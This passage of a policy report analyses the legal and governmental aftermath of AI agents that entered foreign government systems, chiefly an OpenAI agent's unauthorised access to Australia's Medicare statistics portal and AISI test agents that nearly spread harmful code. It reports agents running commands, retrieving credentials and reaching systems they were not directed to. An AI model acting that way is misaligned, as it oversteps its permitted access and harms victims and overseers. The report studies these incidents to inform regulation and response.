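| State instructions, direction or control (Article 8) | No sign that the US government had any part in the run | Not needed |
| Later adoption by the state (Article 11) | Not so far | Not needed |

Article 8 sets a high standard. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice found that financing, training and equipping rebels did not make the United States legally responsible for their acts. It would have needed effective control of the operations in question. A government that only regulates a company or buys its products has much less control than that, and even OpenAI did not direct its agent to enter the portal.

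A state is unlikely to be responsible for a private company's accident, but the most plausible way it could become responsible is by adopting the act as its own. After Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the occupation became Iran's own act once its government endorsed it and decided to continue it. Similar reasoning would apply if an American intelligence agency learned of an accidental intrusion by a company's AI agent and kept the access open for the agency's own use. Defending the company in public would not be enough to make the state responsible.

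### If AISI's agents had succeeded abroad

AISI's agents failed, but they came close in one respect when an agent briefly had access to a suspicious user's isolated test machine while the user tested the harmful code. Willison reproduces AISI's account of this.

If the maintainer of the open-source project had accepted the code and it had then disabled computers at a French ministry, Britain could not have argued that the agents were acting on their own. Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state even when the organ exceeds its authority, and AISI's staff had launched the agents and deliberately given them internet access. The United States would not have been responsible merely because the agents used Anthropic's model, since a British body was running it. In 2022, a UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons likewise affirmed that states remain responsible for wrongful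 acts involving such systems.

International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence, causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) discusses how to assess responsibility when partly autonomous systems cause harm. For a government's own agents, autonomy makes little difference to whose act it was, but more to whether the act broke a rule.

The most relevant rule is sovereignty. According to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding 2017 study by independent experts, one state's cyber operation violates another's sovereignty if, for example, it causes physical damage or loss of function there. Disabling a ministry's computers would probably qualify, but copying a few files might not. France holds that merely penetrating its systems can be a violation, while Britain has long denied that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. The two governments could therefore agree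 on the facts and still disagree about whether Britain had acted unlawfully. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs would not help France much, because it requires coercion and the agents were trying to solve a test rather than coerce France.

If there was a breach, Britain would have to stop the activity and make full reparation, by restoring the systems, paying compensation or apologising. It could plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control, but that defence fails if Britain caused the situation itself. A private French victim could sue a company such as OpenAI, but the British government would probably claim immunity in a French court, so the victim would have to rely on France to raise the matter with London.

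### Whether due diligence binds

A state can also be at fault for failing to stop someone else's harmful acts. In the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. The *Tallinn Manual* applies this rule to cyber operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. The state whose territory is used must take the measures it reasonably can to end them, but most of the manual's experts rejected a general duty to prevent such operations or to monitor networks.

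Governments disagree about whether international law binds states not to knowingly let their territory be used for cyber operations that wrong other states. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan are among those that treat this rule as binding. They can argue that a general rule about territory already covers computers. The United States and Britain have said that they don't see enough state practice to establish a binding rule. They can point out that in 2015 a UN group of government experts included nearly the same wording in its voluntary norms, which suggests that it wasn't already an obligation. Australia takes a middle position, that a state should take reasonable steps to end a wrongful act if it knows the act is coming from its territory and can stop it.

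The two countries that host the best-known developer and the best-known testing institute are thus among the main doubters.

The dispute over whether the duty is binding would not have changed the outcome for Medicare, because the American government did not know of the intrusion, which lasted about an hour, and the consequences were not serious. A repeat could be different. Most of the *Tallinn* experts thought a state could also breach the duty if it should have known, and the US government now knows that agents on American servers have entered foreign systems. If a developer told the government about an attack still in progress and officials did nothing, Australia would have a credible legal claim if the duty is binding, but only a political complaint if it is not.

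### What a victim state may do

| Response | When it is lawful | Australia after Medicare | France in the invented AISI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest, or unfriendly but lawful steps such as cancelling contracts | At any time | Yes | Yes |
| Claim for reparation | After a wrongful act by the other state | Very weak | Good, if Britain breached a rule |
| Countermeasures | After a wrongful act, within strict limits | No | Possibly |
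| Force | In self-defence against an armed attack | No | No |

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as disrupting the responsible state's servers, that a victim state takes to make that state meet its obligations. Under Articles 49 to 54 of the Commission's articles, it must not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. Except in urgent cases, the victim must first demand that the other state comply. Because a countermeasure cannot be a punishment, France would have no grounds for one once AISI had stopped its runs and Britain had offered compensation.

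Australia could not take countermeasures against the United States over Medicare, because it has no good claim that the United States broke the law. Australia could still take legal action against OpenAI, or stop buying from it, without relying on international law.

Under the plea of necessity in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state facing a dangerous swarm of AI agents may interfere with computers abroad even if it doesn't know who is responsible. The interference must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Shutting down a relay server might qualify if agents were using it to disable hospitals, but not if they were using it to disable a statistics portal.

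Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. A cyber operation qualifies if its effects are comparable to those of a serious military attack, such as many deaths or widespread destruction. None of the incidents of 2026 came close to that threshold. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought the attacker's intent was irrelevant to whether an operation is an armed attack, so in theory an accident could count. But self-defence must also be necessary, and bombing a data centre is not necessary if a request would get the agents switched off. A government that acts on a wrong attribution is responsible for the harm it causes.

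## How governments respond

Australia had no good legal claim against the United States over the Medicare intrusion and little prospect of convicting OpenAI. It could still find out what had happened, repair its own procedures and write new rules. The government's emails and text messages from September are now public and show in unusual detail how it handled an undirected incident.

### From intrusion to disclosure

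| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the intrusion by this date | 54 |
| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles and does not mention it | 20 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox at 2.42 am | 9 |
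| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email at 2.12 pm | 1 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate | 4 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 4 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 3 |
| 24 September | The government discloses the intrusion | 2 |

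Reports usually give the wait between the intrusion and the email as 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. Measured in either time zone alone, the wait was just under 83 days.

### What each delay cost

The flaw stayed open for the first 54 days because nobody knew about it. No evidence has emerged that anyone else used it, so the delay probably created only a risk of harm.

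The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the intrusion but had not told Services Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and other outlets, reports that OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation so it could give agencies a detailed account, but concedes it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for Services Australia to close the hole. OpenAI could also have given that warning when Altman met Marles, although Altman may not have known about the intrusion by then.

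OpenAI's email then sat unread for more than 35 hours in a public inbox that was prone to hoaxes and that staff checked only once a day. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, adds that OpenAI had used AI to write parts of the message, though people checked it. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said that attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about 10 hours, according to Head Topics. A 35-hour delay is far too long by that measure, but this flaw was not public, so the danger was smaller.

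The government had some warning that Services Australia might respond slowly. In 2024, Information Age reported that auditors had found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents "partly effective". The Australian National Audit Office says the agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it.

The coordinators did not hear what the Signals Directorate already knew for four more days. The tabled documents, which Information Age examined, show that the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute also waited nine days from the email. Meanwhile, OpenAI had written separately to the Victorian health department on 10 September and to the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September. Until the coordinators were involved, probably nobody in Canberra could see that one company's agents had been active at several Australian bodies.

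Services Australia also took 12 days to contact OpenAI, which had offered a briefing in its first email. If the agency had phoned on 11 September and asked what else OpenAI's agents had touched in Australia, it might have got the whole list. OpenAI did not contact the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September, because it had judged that the activity there fell below its disclosure threshold.

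The government went public five days after the prime minister's office learned of the intrusion. Staff were worried that OpenAI would announce it first. On 16 September the company had published a framework for reporting misalignment with six cases, which did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that cases affecting outsiders go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track".

The speed of the announcement may have made it less accurate. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had written data to a government database. The Record, a cyber security news site, later found from archived copies of the portal that it allowed guest access. The files attributed to the agent might have been chart images, which the portal creates whenever a visitor requests a chart. Chart requests would not explain the commands and retrieved credentials that OpenAI later described, and Services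 Australia confirmed a flaw. But neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs by early October, so outsiders could not determine whether the agent had deliberately written data to the database.

### The taskforce and the hearing

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a taskforce to review whether existing procedures suited AI-related incidents. The other members were the cyber coordinator, the Office of AI, the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The members knew what had gone wrong, but several of them were reviewing their own conduct.

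Australia already had a more independent model than the taskforce. A 2024 law set up a Cyber Incident Review Board with its own chair, standing members and expert panel, and included provisions on the board's independence (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). Such a board is better suited to a review that can wait until the immediate response is over. The taskforce could report within weeks, in time to influence legislation the government was already drafting.

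The Australian Parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised and said that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). No independent party appears to have checked that review. The same post mentions a notice from OpenAI about a sixth affected Australian government site.

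Both companies told parliament at the hearing that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report. They currently decide for themselves whether to disclose these intrusions. A legal duty would keep a company that reports honestly from looking worse than a rival that stays silent.

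On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Much of what the public knows about the Australian government's delays comes from these pages, while OpenAI's delays are known from other sources.

### The recommendations and the planned regulator

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the taskforce's recommendations. It published them but withheld the full report, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. According to Information Age, Marles said the report "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place ...". That is difficult to reconcile with the two weeks between a message reaching a public inbox and the public announcement, and nobody outside government can read the evidence for his claim.

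The main proposal is an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government rapidly of an incident. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, adds that the standards would require security controls at every stage of a model's development and deployment. Covering every stage matters because the Medicare agent was an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release, so rules that applied only once a product went on sale would not have covered it.

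The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the qualified people will come from. An institute that tests only finished models would also have learned nothing about the Medicare agent in June.

Australia can enforce these rules mainly by controlling access to its market, since they would apply to frontier companies that want to operate there. OpenAI has other interests in the country, including a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). A developer with no Australian business would have much less to lose. Computertrends reports that the plan includes mandatory assessment of open models, but assessing a model does not stop someone abroad from running it.

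The government promised its AI standards by the end of 2026 and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. The size of the penalties, the reporting deadline and the scope of the planned "failure to prevent" offence are not yet settled.

### Who has to report, and to whom

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must the developer tell a foreign victim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | A serious incident, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | No |
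| EU code of practice | Companies that have signed it | The same, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | No |
| California, Senate Bill 53 | Developers of frontier models | Loss of control that injures or kills, a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes one materially more likely | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
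| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California | 72 hours | No |
| Australia's proposal | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents | "Rapid", with no figure yet | Not settled |

Illinois lawmakers have also worked on rules for frontier models, so a developer should check their current status before assuming that New York's deadline is the shortest in the United States.

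All four existing rules require developers to report to a regulator or an emergency office. A developer in California whose AI agent entered a Kenyan hospital's computer systems could comply with all of them without telling the hospital. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government and to other state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

The Medicare intrusion would probably not have triggered any of them, because it injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. The EU Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though it is debatable how far that exemption covers the largest models. Of the five, only Australia's proposal would clearly be triggered by misaligned behaviour itself, before any serious harm.

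If the deadlines had applied, counting from 12 August, the warning would have come 26 days earlier under New York's, 24 days earlier under the EU code's five-day limit and 14 days earlier under California's. None would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. A deadline that starts at discovery can give a company a reason not to look, so a reporting duty works best alongside a duty to monitor.

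A useful rule would add a short notice to the owner of the affected system. The notice would only need to include the time, the address, the weakness and a telephone number. The full investigation could follow weeks later.

One argument against a very low reporting threshold is that an agency that gets ten notices a week about failed requests may overlook one that reports an intrusion. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations, and many of those contacts were harmless. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring immediate notice of successful access and a monthly list of failed attempts.

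### Washington, Brussels and Beijing

The United States has responded mostly with inquiries and promises. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Reuters reported on 30 September that an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had confirmed an industry-wide investigation covering OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Investigators can obtain records that a company would not publish, but they work too slowly to help a victim during an incident.

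On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the commitments include internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Outside auditors could find the kind of monitoring gap that OpenAI missed in July. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a foreign government should not rely on it.

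The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The wiki case would be a weak reason to use these powers, because it caused only some clutter. German authorities could reasonably ask OpenAI for an explanation, but they would struggle to show that a serious incident had occurred.

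After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a wider dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement refers to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In an incident, it will matter whether each side has someone on duty who can reach the major developers at night. The two governments could test this with an exercise in which each asks the other to trace an invented intrusion.

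### The first day of a worse incident

Suppose that at 2 am on a Sunday, hospitals across one region of a mid-sized country lose access to patient records. Their logs contain thousands of varied attempts to break in, made within an hour from rented machines in two foreign countries. Nobody has demanded money, and the government does not know whether the cause is a criminal, a state or somebody's test.

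| Time | Decisions |
|---|---|
| First hour | Disconnect affected systems, switch hospitals to paper, copy the logs |
| Hours 1 to 4 | Contact developers and cloud companies, and ask them to stop matching runs and keep the records |
| Hours 4 to 12 | Warn other governments |
| Hours 12 to 24 | Tell the public what has failed, without naming a culprit |
| Days 2 to 7 | Compare the victims' logs with the companies' records, and have an outsider check both |
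| Weeks 2 to 4 | Decide whether to name those responsible, and whether to restrict a company |
| After that | Seek compensation, publish a review and change the rules |

Disconnecting affected systems comes first because it helps whatever the cause. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises boards to accept that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable while staff fix them. That is sensible for a statistics portal, but an outage at a hospital can harm patients, so somebody should decide beforehand which systems staff may cut off without asking.

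**Contacting the developers** is the easiest of the later steps, and only they can match the traffic to an agent's run. The main argument against it is that a developer may be at fault and could use the warning to prepare its story or, at worst, delete records. The government may also reveal which hospital systems are weak. It can limit both risks by sending the same short request to every major developer at once, with times and addresses but no description of the damage. It needs to have the developers' telephone numbers on file before the incident.

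**Having the system stopped** is the only step that acts on the source when the source is an agent on a company's machines. The government should first ask the developer to stop the single run, and widen the request to the account and then the model only if needed. Stopping one research run does the developer little harm, even if the run turns out not to be the source. Switching off a commercial model would also cut off its other customers, possibly including hospitals. A sudden stop can also destroy evidence held in a machine's memory or leave a change half finished. The developer should save the state of the run first if that takes minutes, but not if it takes hours. If the developer refuses, the government has to ask the country where the machines are, which is one reason to contact officials there early.

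**Preserving the logs** will conflict with restoring hospital systems, because technicians can get wards working faster by wiping machines, which removes traces of the incident. Patients have to come first, but technicians can copy the records of firewalls and other network equipment without delaying the wards, and those records often show where the traffic came from. The government should also ask companies to suspend automatic deletion and to keep customers' records sealed until a court or an agreed third party opens them.

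**Warning other states** early could prevent a good deal of damage, but a warning may also leak details of an unfixed flaw, as happened with PHP, or lead foreign hospitals to disconnect unnecessarily.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the warning leads 100 foreign hospitals to disconnect for a few hours, at $20,000 each, or $2 million in total. If the agents do attack, the warning saves 20 of those hospitals from losses of $1 million each, or $20 million in total. The warning is worth sending if the chance of further attacks is above 10%, and the chance is very likely higher than that after a successful attack on a whole region. The sender should list addresses and symptoms and state that the cause is unknown.

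### The following weeks

By the end of the first day the public will know that the hospitals have failed, and rumours like those about the November outages could spread if the government says nothing. It should therefore describe the effects at once and treat public attribution as a separate decision.

Naming the responsible party early lets other victims search their logs for the same agent and puts pressure on the developer to cooperate. If the developer confirms that the agent was its own, there is little reason to wait. Without that confirmation, the case for delay is much stronger, because an accusation is hard to withdraw and the technical details may change, as The Record's questions about the Medicare files illustrate. A government can publish in stages, stating what it has confirmed, what the company claims and what nobody has checked.

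Waiting has drawbacks too, and officials can easily use uncertainty as an excuse to delay. A fixed schedule for statements, such as one every third day, would make it harder to hold back news merely because it is embarrassing.

The case for **restricting the company** depends on whether it can show that the problem has stopped. If the agents' run has ended and outsiders have seen the records, a ban in the first week achieves little. It could also end the cooperation that the investigation depends on and discourage other developers from reporting incidents. If the company cannot say which of its agents are still connected to the internet, the government has a good reason to restrict it the same day.

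A restriction should address the fault that caused the incident. After a failure in training, the natural demand is that the company keep its training runs off the live internet until an independent party has tested their isolation. OpenAI voluntarily met the first part of this demand in the autumn by taking its training runs off the live internet. Banning the company's public chatbot would punish customers without changing how the company trains its models. Only the country where the company trains can directly order it to isolate its training runs, so a foreign victim has to bargain with contracts and market access. Australia has real bargaining power of this kind, but it is limited because Australia also wants the company's investment.

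If several developers train their models in similar ways, longer restrictions on the one that was caught may also move customers to a competitor whose models have the same fault and which is less open about it. New rules should therefore cover the whole industry, even when one company's incident prompted them.

### Escalation when the cause is unknown

The most dangerous decision is whether to retaliate against another state. In the hospital case, ministers will be tired and under pressure, and some of the traffic may come from a rival's territory. If they retaliate whenever they are 80% sure that a rival ordered an attack, and their confidence is accurate, one retaliation in five will hit a country that did not order the attack.

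In the first days, it is safer for governments to take only steps that would be right whether or not another government ordered the incident. These include disconnecting affected systems, copying logs, asking for the AI run to be stopped and warning allies. They exclude expelling diplomats and disrupting foreign servers, which make sense mainly if a government gave the order.

A hostile state could exploit this patience by attacking and then blaming a runaway agent. That risk is real, but a government can delay assigning blame without delaying its defence. The hospitals can block the traffic and restore their systems while investigators work, and the government can still respond a week later with better evidence. The case for waiting weakens if the attack continues, spreads to other essential services or starts killing people. The government may then have to interrupt the machines doing the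 damage before it knows who controls them, and it should tell the host country that it intends nothing more.

It is worth calling the rival government early. The caller should ask, without accusing anyone, whether any company or agency there has an AI run connecting to the listed addresses. As with the developers, a quick denial would prove little. A better answer would be an offer to search and a time for the next call.

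If a government quietly puts its cyber forces on alert after an incident, the other side may detect the activity and take it as confirmation that an attack is coming. A government that has to raise its readiness should therefore tell the other side what it is doing and why. It should also make sure that none of its automated systems can strike back without a person's approval, because a mistake by a second AI system could turn an accident into a conflict.
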